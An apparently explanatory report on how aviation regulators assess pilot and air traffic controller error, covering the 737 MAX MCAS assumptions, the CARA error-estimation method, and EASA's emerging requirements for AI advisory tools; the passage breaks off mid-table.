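Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of large aeroplane, the manufacturer must show a regulator that the design is safe. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both set numerical targets for equipment failures, down to about one per billion flight hours for the most serious failures, but neither sets a target for pilot error. If the warning of a failure is clear and the response is not too demanding, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots respond correctly, which is equivalent to a human error probability (HEP) of zero in a nuclear risk assessment.

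### Targets for equipment failures

The main safety rule for aircraft systems is numbered 25.1309 in both Europe and the United States. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European rule and its guidance, which EASA calls an acceptable means of compliance (AMC). The American guidance is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B. Neither set of guidance is binding.

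The manufacturer starts by listing the aeroplane's failure conditions. A failure condition is a state, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that results from one or more failures or errors. The manufacturer grades each condition by its effects, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest allowed frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
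| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or physical distress for passengers | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in 1 billion |

The rules use terms such as "extremely improbable", and the guidance gives the corresponding probabilities. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may result in a catastrophic failure condition.

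The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one such accident in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so it assumed an aeroplane had 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. EASA admits the number 100 was arbitrary. The FAA has kept the targets because aircraft designed to them have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

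At one in a billion per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one loss in about 330 years from each such condition.

### When the manufacturer may rely on the crew

Many failures are harmless only if the pilots respond to them. For these, both agencies ask the manufacturer to check that the system provides the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the response in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, and in complex situations it may need to confirm their judgement in a simulator or in flight.

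The agencies then rule out the next step in a nuclear analysis, which is to calculate the probability of crew error. In EASA's 2021 text and the FAA's 2024 circular, such quantitative assessments are "not currently considered feasible". The manufacturer can treat the pilots' response as "satisfactorily accomplished" if they can recognise the warning and the response does not cause excessive workload. The FAA adds that the response should not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety-related tasks. If the response fails these tests, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system, and cannot instead enter a pilot failure rate, such as 5%, in the safety calculation.

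Designers of collision-avoidance systems make a similar assumption when they use a standard model of how quickly and strongly pilots respond to an advisory.

The assumption can also affect the severity grade, and this effect may be larger. Both agencies list the crew's ability to recognise and counter a failure among the factors that reduce its severity. Suppose a fault would destroy the aeroplane if the pilots did nothing, but would only significantly increase their workload if they responded correctly. If the manufacturer grades the fault as major instead of catastrophic, the rules allow it to happen 10,000 times as often, and the ban on single failures no longer applies.

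Suppose the fault happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the rate allowed for a major failure condition, and crews fail to respond in 1% of cases. The fault would then destroy one aeroplane every 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the target rate for a catastrophic failure. The fleet of 1,000 would lose one aeroplane about every three years. To meet the catastrophic target, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 cases, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 error-free trials.

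The 2024 circular partly addresses this problem. The FAA now tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and not to use crew action in place of proper system design. If a late response would have severe effects, the manufacturer may have to treat the fault as an unsafe operating condition. That leads to requirements to warn the crew and evaluate their response, but does not automatically restore the stricter failure rate.

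### A fault tree with and without pilot error

A fault tree starts from an outcome and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a motor that trims the aeroplane's nose up or down starts running by itself only if two electronic channels fail together, which happens once in a million flight hours. An alarm then tells the pilots to switch the motor off. The aeroplane is lost if the alarm fails, which it does in 1 of 10,000 such events, or if the alarm works and the pilots fail to respond. With *p* as the pilots' probability of failure:

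losses per flight hour = 0.000001 × (0.0001 + 0.9999 × *p*)

| Pilots' probability of failure | Losses per flight hour | Compared with the catastrophic target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 times better |
| 0.001 | 1 in 910 million | about the same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 99 million | 10 times worse |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3.3 million | 300 times worse |

Setting the probability to 0.01 instead of zero makes the calculated risk about 100 times higher, so the design no longer meets its target. The FAA may accept a result up to three times over the catastrophic target because such calculations are imprecise, but this result is ten times over.

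The assumption can also lead engineers to work on the wrong problem. If the probability of pilot error is set to zero, every calculated loss involves a failed alarm, so making the alarm ten times as reliable makes the aeroplane appear ten times as safe. If the probability is 0.01, the same improvement reduces the risk by less than 1%, and the money would be better spent on a clearer warning or an automatic cut-off.

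Even without knowing the true HEP, the manufacturer can calculate how high it could be before the design misses its target. In this example the limit is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. Demonstrating that level directly would take about 3,300 error-free trials, so the design depends on pilots being more reliable than the manufacturer could readily show. If the limit had been 0.3, the assumption would hardly matter. This kind of check has a basis in the FAA's circular, which recommends that a manufacturer unable to validate a critical assumption build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain value.

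### Equipment that allows for mistakes

A separate rule, 25.1302, addresses pilot error through flight deck design. It applies to equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. Under EASA's version, pilots must have the controls and information they need, in a clear and usable form. The equipment must behave predictably and allow pilots to intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that the manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. This requirement does not cover deliberate harm or errors of skill in flying the aeroplane by hand.

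A manufacturer can meet the requirement on errors in several ways. It can make a mistake visible and reversible, for example by showing a new flight plan for review before the pilots activate it. It can make the effects of a mistake evident and ensure that the aeroplane can still fly and land safely. Or it can make the mistake harder to commit. For example, many aeroplanes have guards over the switches that disconnect the generator drives, because pilots cannot reconnect the drives in flight. EASA generally prefers designs that let pilots detect and correct errors, and warns that too many protections can become a nuisance that crews find ways around.

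EASA wrote the rule partly because manufacturers had sometimes relied on training or procedures to compensate for features they knew contributed to errors. The agency wants a balance between design, training and procedures.

The manufacturer can show compliance by comparing the design with one that EASA has already approved, describing how the design handles errors, analysing the pilots' tasks, or observing pilots using it in a simulator or an aeroplane. Equipment should receive more scrutiny the more novel, complex and integrated it is. For a new way of managing displays, the manufacturer should run typical scenarios in simulation, because analysis alone is not enough.

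These evaluations look for possible errors but do not measure how often they occur. EASA considers it infeasible to set a criterion for error frequency. It also warns against taking an error-free evaluation as proof of a good design, since the scenarios may have been too easy. If pilots do make errors, the cause could be the design, the procedures, too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario. This advice is sound, but an aircraft manufacturer that had not written down its assumptions could use it to explain away an awkward result. EASA does ask manufacturers to state each scenario's objectives and assumptions in advance, whereas NUREG-0711 requires applicants to decide before the test which results are acceptable.

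In its guidance, EASA says that in most cases nobody can predict the probability of a pilot error well enough to show compliance, but a manufacturer may try if it establishes that its method is valid.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious failure of these assumptions involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automation that could push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down without a command from the pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) describes preliminary findings that MCAS activated in response to erroneous input.

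Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, according to the aviation magazine Flying. Runaway trim is a familiar fault in which the trim motor keeps running by itself, and the remedy is to switch the motor off. The magazine links this assumption to Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of pilot training.

The cockpit warnings were much less clear than those a single trim fault would produce. On the Ethiopian flight, the automation repeatedly forced the nose down while alarms shook, clacked and lit up, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019).

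The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both foreign investigations, examined Boeing's original safety assessments of MCAS, and set out its concerns in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed in its functional hazard assessments, in which a manufacturer grades the severity of failures. If the manufacturer is too optimistic about the crew at this step, it can grade a failure as less severe than it is, and every later calculation can be correct but based on the wrong grade.

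The NTSB criticised the gap between the pilot response assumed in certification and what crews did when several alarms sounded at once. It did not analyse whether the pilots acted well. The crashes alone do not provide a human error probability (HEP), because they leave out any crews who handled the same fault successfully.

They do show why a manufacturer should not judge a warning in isolation. Suppose 1% of crews would miss a trim fault that happened alone, and 30% would miss it amid several other alarms. If the false signal that starts the trim motor always sets off those alarms too, the 1% figure applies to a situation that never occurs. In the fault tree above, using the correct figure of 30% would make the calculated risk about 30 times higher.

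In September 2019, the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers account for how pilots respond to multiple alerts, and to develop better tools and methods for validating assumptions about pilots. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the NTSB found FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to consider several alerts together.

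### Changes since the accidents

The FAA's immediate actions addressed the aircraft itself, with an emergency airworthiness directive after the Lion Air crash and an emergency order of prohibition after the Ethiopian Airlines crash (FAA, 2021). Changes to the general certification method took longer.

Section 115 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 instructed the FAA to emphasise that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them. The FAA did so in its circular of 30 August 2024, which replaced one from 1988. Three days earlier, it had published an amendment to 25.1309 that added the "hazardous" category, which the European system already had.

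Under the FAA's new circular, manufacturers should consider pilots' response time, any other assumptions about their ability to detect and diagnose a failure, and the danger of relying too much on pilots. If pilots may not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer should work out the consequences and decide what to change. The corresponding passages in EASA's 2021 text do not include the warnings about overreliance and late responses. But the FAA's paragraphs on crew action give no standard response time and still let the manufacturer treat a response that passes its checks as certain.

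This is an improvement, mainly because it lets reviewers challenge the assumption. A reviewer who reads "pilots respond within four seconds" can ask where that figure came from, but has no figure to question if the analysis includes only the statement that the crew switches off the motor. However, a manufacturer could document a poor assumption thoroughly and still get credit for it if the reviewers agreed.

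EASA has acknowledged a similar problem. In a proposal reported by FlightGlobal, it said that crews' observed behaviour may differ from what manufacturers assumed in certification, which could invalidate a safety assessment.

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association published a general process for human error analysis in December 2024. GAMA (2024) offers it as an optional resource for companies to use alongside their own methods. The process covers errors that analysts predict, not those observed in an evaluation or test.

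### The case for an all-or-nothing assumption

The best argument for the assumption is that using a human error probability instead could make certification worse. Estimates for an unfamiliar failure may be uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to choose the favourable end. An analyst who entered 0.0005 instead of 0.005 in the fault tree would turn a failing design into a passing one, and the regulator would have little evidence to object with. Under the present guidance, a manufacturer whose warning is confusing has to persuade specialists that pilots will recognise it, or change the design, and cannot rely on a low error probability instead.

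Crews also deal with situations that designers did not foresee. EASA describes crews' ability to assess changing conditions and make reasoned decisions as a positive contribution to safety. If manufacturers could never rely on pilots, they would have to add automatic protection against every fault, and the added complexity would introduce new faults.

Like pilot errors, mistakes in a system's requirements and software design are not given a failure probability. Both agencies accept that no manufacturer can test every state of a complex system, so they rely on development assurance to address these mistakes. This is a disciplined process of specifying, checking and testing that becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become worse. The human factors rules do something comparable for pilots.

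These arguments justify caution about calculating a human error probability, but not setting it to zero, the most favourable estimate possible, when other probabilities in the calculation are as small as one in a billion. The specialists who judge whether a warning is recognisable usually know which fault they are discussing, but the pilots have to identify it from the alarms.

A reasonable compromise would keep the present checks and add a calculation that works backward from the fault tree. For each design, the manufacturer would report the highest human error probability (HEP) at which the design still met its target, without claiming to know the actual HEP. Regulators could then ask for simulator trials or another layer of protection where the reported HEP was very small. This would take little extra work because the manufacturer has already built the fault trees. The calculation would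 need to include failures whose severity grade depends on how the crew responds, or it would miss the problem that the NTSB identified in the MCAS assessments.

### Advice that is wrong without a warning

The assumption is hard to extend to an AI adviser that gives plausible but wrong advice. The manufacturer must first show that the system provides an indication that pilots will recognise, and a wrong recommendation comes with none. Under the agencies' own criteria, the manufacturer should therefore not get credit for pilots rejecting the recommendation unless other instruments or the aeroplane's behaviour would reveal the mistake in time.

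Aviation regulators have dealt with silent errors before by setting a numerical limit on how often equipment may produce them. For example, the attitude display shows pilots whether the aeroplane is climbing, descending or banking. Under EASA's guidance, it should show dangerously incorrect information without a warning no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. An error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in bank is generally considered dangerous.

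The adviser from the earlier examples falls far short of this standard. If it makes one recommendation per flight hour and 2% are wrong, it gives bad advice without warning 200,000 times as often as the standard allows for the display. If only one wrong recommendation in 1,000 were dangerous, the adviser would still exceed the limit by a factor of 200, or by a factor of 60 if pilots rejected 70% of the dangerous ones.

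A manufacturer could restrict the adviser to subjects on which bad advice does little harm, such as cruising altitude, where a poor recommendation might slightly reduce efficiency. It could also add an independent check that makes otherwise hidden errors noticeable. EASA mentions terrain and collision warnings as a second layer of safety when pilots miss their own errors, and these could also alert pilots if the adviser recommended descending towards a mountain. The check should not depend on the adviser's data, because the FAA lists sensors that supply several systems among its examples of common causes of failure. Pilots would also need enough time to respond, and the manufacturer would again have to consider what other alarms might sound.

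The flight deck rule, 25.1302, offers a way to examine how pilots respond to wrong advice. A manufacturer could reasonably expect crews to accept wrong advice in service, so it could include wrong recommendations in a simulator trial and observe what crews do. EASA sets no criterion for error frequency in such a trial, so the manufacturer and the regulator would have to agree on how many acceptances are too many. EASA's separate proposals on AI address the training and teamwork that AI-based equipment needs.

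## Controller error estimates in European air traffic management

In the European Union, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its system, such as new software that suggests how controllers can keep two aircraft safely apart. The assessment must cover the controllers as well as the software, but it need not include a human error probability (HEP). A provider that wants one can estimate it with CARA, a method designed for controllers, but CARA has no figure for controllers' misplaced trust in the system.

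### One accident in 65 million flight hours

The earlier requirement was EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4. EUROCONTROL is an intergovernmental organisation that works on air traffic management across Europe. ESARR 4 required a provider planning a change to identify the hazards, grade the severity of their effects and set a maximum probability for each hazard. The assessment had to cover people, procedures and equipment, and how they interacted.

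In ESARR 4, EUROCONTROL set a numerical limit only for accidents. Air traffic management could directly contribute to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours of commercial transport. EUROCONTROL left the limits for the four less severe classes to a future revision, once there was enough incident data. The accident limit applied to the whole system at European and national level, so it had to be divided among individual hazards, but ESARR 4 did not prescribe a method.

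Controller errors counted towards the limit, but ESARR 4 did not require a probability for them. A provider could combine quantitative arguments, such as statistical analysis, with qualitative ones, such as professional judgement. It would need an HEP only if it chose to build a fault tree that included the controller's actions.

The severity grades also depended on how well controllers and pilots handled the situation. An incident was serious if two aircraft came within half the minimum separation and neither the controller nor the pilots fully controlled the situation. If the controller or the pilots did control it and could recover, the incident was major, one grade lower. As in aircraft certification, overestimating how well people would perform could lower the severity grade before anyone estimated a probability.

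Brooker (2005) argued that ESARR 4 was defective because it left responsibilities for safety unclear, overstated what its methods could do and would divert scarce resources from real safety improvements. The single accident limit is open to this criticism, because two providers could divide it quite differently and both claim to comply.

### Criteria that the provider chooses

The current rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), no longer prescribe a severity scheme. Instead, the provider sets "safety criteria" for each change. EASA's non-binding *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) explains how.

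The provider first works out which parts of its system the change affects, directly or indirectly. It identifies the hazards, analyses the risk and compares the result with its criteria. It then sets safety requirements for the equipment, procedures and people, and documents the argument in a safety case. If the change does not meet the criteria, the provider must reduce the risk further or abandon the change.

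Requirements for people can cover accuracy, response time, workload, reliability, skills and knowledge. A provider could, for example, require controllers to reject 95% of unsafe proposals within 20 seconds. The guidance does not require the provider to choose a percentage, and the criteria can express risk "numerically or not".

However, an example from EASA is a good argument for choosing one. A criterion that requires accuracy to within 5 metres is incomplete unless it specifies how often the equipment must achieve it, because no equipment is that accurate every time. "The controller will check every proposal" seems incomplete for the same reason.

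### Measures that stand in for risk

It is often very hard to calculate how a new display affects the number of accidents, so the provider can use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk. The provider must be able to justify a causal link between the proxy and the harm, and to treat each proxy independently of the others.

EASA illustrates this with a control tower that replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones. One proxy is head-down time, because controllers who look at their desks for longer have less time to watch the runway. The provider can measure it with cameras and eye-trackers while controllers handle the same traffic with each kind of strip. Another proxy is the share of aircraft given the wrong departure route, with a target such as a reduction of more than 20%.

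The rate of human error can be a proxy. In another example, a wind farm near an airport causes flicker that distracts the tower controllers. Darker glass reduces the flicker but makes aircraft harder to see. The provider measures controllers' error rates in a simulator with different types of glass, and finds that even with the best glass, the rate is higher than before the wind farm was built.

This example does not require an estimate of how many accidents the extra errors would cause. Without one, the provider cannot calculate whether an improvement elsewhere, such as better radar, compensates for the errors. EASA accepts that the provider may still be able to make a convincing, though subjective, argument.

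For software that proposes conflict resolutions, an obvious proxy is the share of unsafe proposals that controllers accept (30% in the earlier adviser example). This proxy alone could make a useful tool look bad, because it leaves out any conflicts the tool helps controllers find that they would otherwise miss. If the tool does help in this way, the provider would do better to count all unsafe instructions and missed conflicts in the same simulated traffic, with and without the tool.

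The provider must also monitor whether critical proxies stay at the predicted level once the change is in service. Head-down time is easy to monitor, but accepted mistakes are harder because they may go unnoticed if the aircraft happen to miss each other. The provider could replay recorded traffic to look for them.

### How CARA produces a probability

Gibson and Kirwan's *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases* describes Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), a method for quantifying controller error. CARA adapts the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which analysts have also adapted for railways and nuclear plants. Like SPAR-H, CARA multiplies a base probability to account for poor conditions.

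The analyst first picks the generic task that best matches the real one. CARA has 13 of these, including the following.

| Generic task | Base HEP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique and trusted alarm with sound and a visual signal | 0.0004 | none given |
| Give an instruction (verbal slips) | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Search the radar display or flight strips, with some confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
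| Solve a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | placeholder value |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Notice an unexpected change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The analyst then chooses the error-producing conditions that apply. Each has a maximum effect, *E*, the factor by which it could multiply the HEP at its worst. The analyst judges what proportion of that effect is present, *P*, from 0.05 for a very weak effect to 1 for the full effect. The formula is:

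HEP = base × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *P*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *P*₂ + 1] × …

Time pressure, for example, has a maximum effect of 11. If the analyst judges that a fifth of it is present, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3.

#### Where the figures came from

Gibson and Kirwan took the base values from an existing database of human error probabilities, published research on air traffic control, simulations and, where necessary, expert judgement. Where they had enough data, they combined the results using a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the error rates. Two studies with error rates of 0.001 and 0.1 would give a base value of 0.01, whereas an ordinary average would give about 0.05. When rates vary this widely, the geometric mean reasonably represents a typical task but understates the average risk across all the tasks.

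Four of the 13 base values are placeholders that need more data. They cover identifying a routine conflict, solving a conflict, planning aircraft into and out of a sector (the block of airspace a controller is responsible for), and managing routine traffic. These tasks make up much of a controller's job and include the ones that conflict-resolution software would change most.

The maximum effects have weaker support because they came from the values in other HRA methods, including HEART and SPAR-H, rather than from measurements of controllers. Gibson and Kirwan considered this adequate for the short term, planned to check the conditions against incident data and advised caution with some of the figures.

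Trials of CARA used three existing safety cases, for a landing guidance system, a display of aircraft positions and identities at an airport, and a low-visibility procedure, and produced 27 assessments. In the landing guidance case, the results were generally within a factor of 10 of those from HEART. But some agreement is expected because CARA is based on HEART, and a factor of 10 could easily decide whether a design meets its target. None of the trials compared CARA's predictions with the errors that controllers actually made.

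When the paper appeared, EUROCONTROL was still reviewing CARA and had not released it for use in assessments. SKYbrary's *Controller Action Reliability Assessment* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety library, lists CARA as a technique analysts can use.

### Checking a proposed conflict resolution

Suppose the software proposes turning one aircraft left to keep it away from another. The turn would send it towards a third aircraft, which the software has missed. The controller has to find the third aircraft on the radar display and reject the proposal.

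CARA has no generic task for reviewing automated advice. Searching the display is probably the closest match, so the analyst starts with an error probability of 0.005. Suppose the controller is somewhat rushed, the software does not show which aircraft it considered, and months of good proposals have made the controller less vigilant. The maximum effects below come from CARA, but the proportions are invented.

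| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Poor system feedback | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Low vigilance | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

HEP = 0.005 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 0.06

So the controller would accept about 6% of unsafe proposals. If 2% of all proposals are unsafe, about 0.12% of proposals would lead to an unsafe instruction.

This is much lower than the 1% base value for a controller solving the conflict unaided, but that 1% is one of the placeholders. If controllers working alone fail in only 0.1% of cases, they do slightly worse with the software.

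The 6% estimate is also very sensitive to the analyst's judgement. The HEP would be about 1% if all three conditions were barely present, at a proportion of 0.05, and about 83% if all three were at full effect. Starting from the generic task "solve a conflict" instead of "search the display" would double the result to 12%.

A simulator study could narrow this range fairly cheaply, because a controller can review many proposals in a session, whereas a reactor crew may spend hours on one accident. About 49 independent trials without an error would support a claim that the HEP is below 6%. As with reactor crews, the difficulty would be keeping the trials independent.

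### The missing figure for trust

CARA's 22 error-producing conditions include "trust in system", but it has no maximum effect, so the analyst can't enter it in the formula. The analyst could approximate misplaced trust with other conditions:

- **Low vigilance**, with a maximum effect of 3, could represent a controller who has stopped looking carefully.
- **Little or no independent checking**, also with a maximum of 3, could represent a colleague who relies on the same proposal.
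- **Poor system feedback**, with a maximum of 5, could represent software that hides the reasons for its proposal or the limits of its data.

With all three at full effect, the HEP would be 0.005 × 3 × 3 × 5, or 22.5%, which is still below the 30% in the adviser example. Adding time pressure or choosing a different generic task would raise the HEP, but the analyst would then be using those choices to make up for a missing condition.

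Other effects of automation have no good equivalent in CARA. A persuasive explanation may convince even a controller who is alert and has plenty of time. A controller who sees the software's proposal first may not look for other solutions. If the third aircraft is missing from both the software's data and the radar display, careful checking won't help. CARA does have a condition for unfamiliarity, with a maximum effect of 20, which could represent controllers who have lost the habit of solving conflicts themselves.

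A more basic mismatch is that CARA, as Gibson and Kirwan explain, focuses on general features of human performance and not on errors of commission. Accepting an unsafe proposal is an error of commission, so the example fits it to CARA by treating it as a failure to notice the third aircraft. This leaves out the controller who notices the aircraft and still trusts the software.

Trust also appears in the table of generic tasks, where it makes people more reliable. The HEP is 0.0004 for responding to a trusted alarm and 0.13 for responding to an ordinary visual change on the display. In one of the three safety cases, the designers learned from this kind of comparison how a dedicated alarm could improve controllers' responses.

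A provider could also add an independent alarm for unsafe proposals. If the alarm detected 90% of them, and controllers rejected those but still accepted 6% of the rest, they would accept about 0.6% of unsafe proposals overall, compared with 6% without the alarm. But if controllers came to treat the alarm's silence as proof that a proposal was safe, they would accept every unsafe proposal it missed, or 10% of the total. The provider would therefore need to test controllers on unsafe proposals that do not trigger the alarm.

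### Barriers and human performance in SESAR

SESAR, the European programme that develops new air traffic management technology, assesses safety and human performance separately. Its safety assessments use accident-incident models, each covering one type of accident, such as a mid-air or runway collision. A model shows the barriers between an early problem and the accident. For a mid-air collision, these include traffic planning, conflict resolution, late action by the controller after an alert, and avoidance by the pilots. Each barrier has a success rate, the share of developing accidents that it stops.

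The following figures are invented. Suppose the software makes one proposal per flight hour, 2% of proposals are unsafe, and 1% of the unsafe ones would put two aircraft on course for a collision. A ground alert and the controller's response to it fail in 10% of cases, and the pilots and their onboard warning system fail in 5%. In 99% of the remaining cases the aircraft miss each other by luck.

| Unsafe proposals accepted | Ground alert | Collisions per flight hour | Share of the ESARR 4 accident limit |
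|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Independent of the software | 1 in 1.7 billion | 4% |
| 30% | Independent of the software | 1 in 330 million | 19% |
| 6% | Fails whenever the software is wrong | 1 in 170 million | 39% |
| 30% | Fails whenever the software is wrong | 1 in 33 million | 194% |

On these figures, a shared fault in the software and the alert does more damage than a fivefold increase in the acceptance rate.

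A barrier's success rate usually combines the work of people, procedures and equipment. If a barrier resolves 95% of conflicts, that rate doesn't show how much of the other 5% is controller error. An analyst assessing new software has to split the barrier into smaller parts, and may then need an HEP from CARA, a simulation or expert judgement. Success rates based on past incidents may also be wrong for a new way of working. Mehadhebi (2015), who presents a risk-modelling method used in SESAR, warns that a change may create new accident scenarios that nobody detects until an incident occurs.

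EASA has proposed adding guidance based on SESAR's safety material to the rules on assessing changes. The guidance would cover how to define the scope of a change, analyse its risks and choose safety criteria.

The human performance assessment covers whether the controller's role suits human abilities, the equipment supports the task, the team can work together, and the provider has planned the transition, including training. The evidence comes mostly from task analysis, simulations, questionnaires on workload and situation awareness, and interviews with controllers, and little of it is expressed as probabilities.

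This evidence can improve a design well before anyone could estimate an HEP. If several controllers complain that a proposal covers part of the radar display, the developer can move it. But good scores for workload and awareness do not show that controllers will reject an unsafe proposal, particularly if every proposal in the simulation was sound. If the trial included some unsafe proposals, the safety analyst could also measure how often controllers accepted them.

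### What research on digital assistants has found

The EU-funded SafeTeam project developed three AI assistants for aviation, including one to help en-route controllers. The UK and Spanish aviation authorities helped review them in the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025).

The controllers' assistant forecasts how complex the traffic will be. National authorities have no certification route specifically for such advisory tools. They give certification higher priority when a tool takes a primary role in safety-critical work. While the assistant only advises, the service provider should validate and approve it through its own safety management system under Regulation 2017/373, and the controller remains responsible for the decision.

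This division makes sense if controllers can easily ignore the advice. But the SafeTeam Consortium also warns that repeated use, especially under high workload, may lead to automation bias. An assistant that is still formally advisory could then strongly influence controllers' decisions, and the provider would have to notice that this had happened.

The review suggests monitoring how controllers use the tool with measures such as the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on perceived workload. This could show whether controllers feel overloaded, but automation bias can make work feel easier. The review also lists the number of times controllers intervene as a safety indicator, but fewer interventions could mean either that the assistant has improved or that controllers have stopped checking it.

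The reviewers found no mechanism to detect a decline in the assistant's accuracy over time, and no display of uncertainty in its forecasts. The assistant also did not account for differences in controllers' experience or in procedures between regions, so an acceptance rate measured with experienced controllers in one region might not apply elsewhere, even with the same software.

The SafeTeam Consortium concluded that it would be "premature" to establish a regulatory position. It recommended a formal regulatory review closer to live trials and more research on how confidence, training and controllers' decision-making affect reliability. It did not propose a human error probability (HEP) or an acceptable rate of missed errors.

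Another EU project, TRUSTY, is studying AI for remote towers, where controllers manage an airport from another location using cameras. TRUSTY's *Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures for HMI and UX* (2025) describes measuring controllers' stress and mental load through brain activity and changes in the skin's electrical conductance, so that the system can adapt to the controller's condition. These signals could help identify an overloaded controller, but a controller who calmly accepts a wrong proposal may show no sign of stress, so researchers would still have to compare the signals with what controllers do when the AI is wrong.

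## EASA's proposed requirements for pilots and controllers who work with AI

EASA wrote its flight deck rules for conventional automation and has published guidance on AI since 2021. It wants developers to measure how often an AI system fails and to design the system so that pilots and controllers can understand and overrule it. EASA's main guidance sets no limit on how often pilots and controllers may accept bad advice from the system.

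EASA's proposed requirements were not binding as of September 2026. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), is a concept paper that gives developers early notice of likely requirements, though EASA may already refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA published a formal proposal in November 2025 and a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026.

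### Who decides and who acts

In Issue 02, EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Examples from EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Display that detects nearby aircraft; conflict check during a climb |
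| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose an action | Full | Suggested airport for a diversion; improved landing sequence |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction | Full | Setting up the aeroplane for landing; resolving conflicts between aircraft |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and shares tasks with the user | Partial | Virtual co-pilot beside a single human pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts while the user responds to alerts | Limited | One person supervising several drones |
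| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Fully autonomous flights or control of a sector |

The adviser in the earlier examples is at Level 1B. Software that proposes a turn for an aircraft is also at Level 1B if the controller gives the instruction, but at Level 2A if the software sends the instruction automatically and the controller can stop it.

The difference matters when the user is not paying attention. Suppose controllers read 90% of wrong proposals and accept 30% of those they read. At Level 1B, an unread proposal has no effect, so 27% of wrong proposals lead to a wrong instruction. At Level 2A, the unread 10% also take effect, which raises the figure to 37%.

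The level depends on the system's full capability and stays fixed during operation. An applicant who is unsure should assume the higher level. But the level reflects the user's formal authority, not how much the user relies on the system. Controllers who accept almost every Level 1B proposal have little more practical influence than they would at Level 2A.

EASA considers existing human factors guidance sufficient for Level 1A systems because it expects them to change neither the user's work nor how the user interacts with equipment. That expectation is doubtful for a display that finds nearly all nearby aircraft, because pilots may search less carefully for the ones it misses.

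In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that analyses information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision. In 2024, EASA was aiming to implement Level 2 around 2035 and did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. The requirements for Level 1 are therefore likely to matter first.

### Explanations that help someone disagree

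The applicant first identifies the users, their responsibilities and the training they are assumed to have (Objective CO-01). It then documents how the users will share tasks with the AI, including when the AI performs badly (CO-04), and involves user representatives in design and testing (CO-05).

From Level 1B upwards, the AI should also be able to explain its results to the user. For some of these objectives, EASA describes "anticipated means of compliance", an early indication of what it might accept as evidence.

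| Objective | What the applicant should do | What EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide how much explanation each output needs | Nothing specific |
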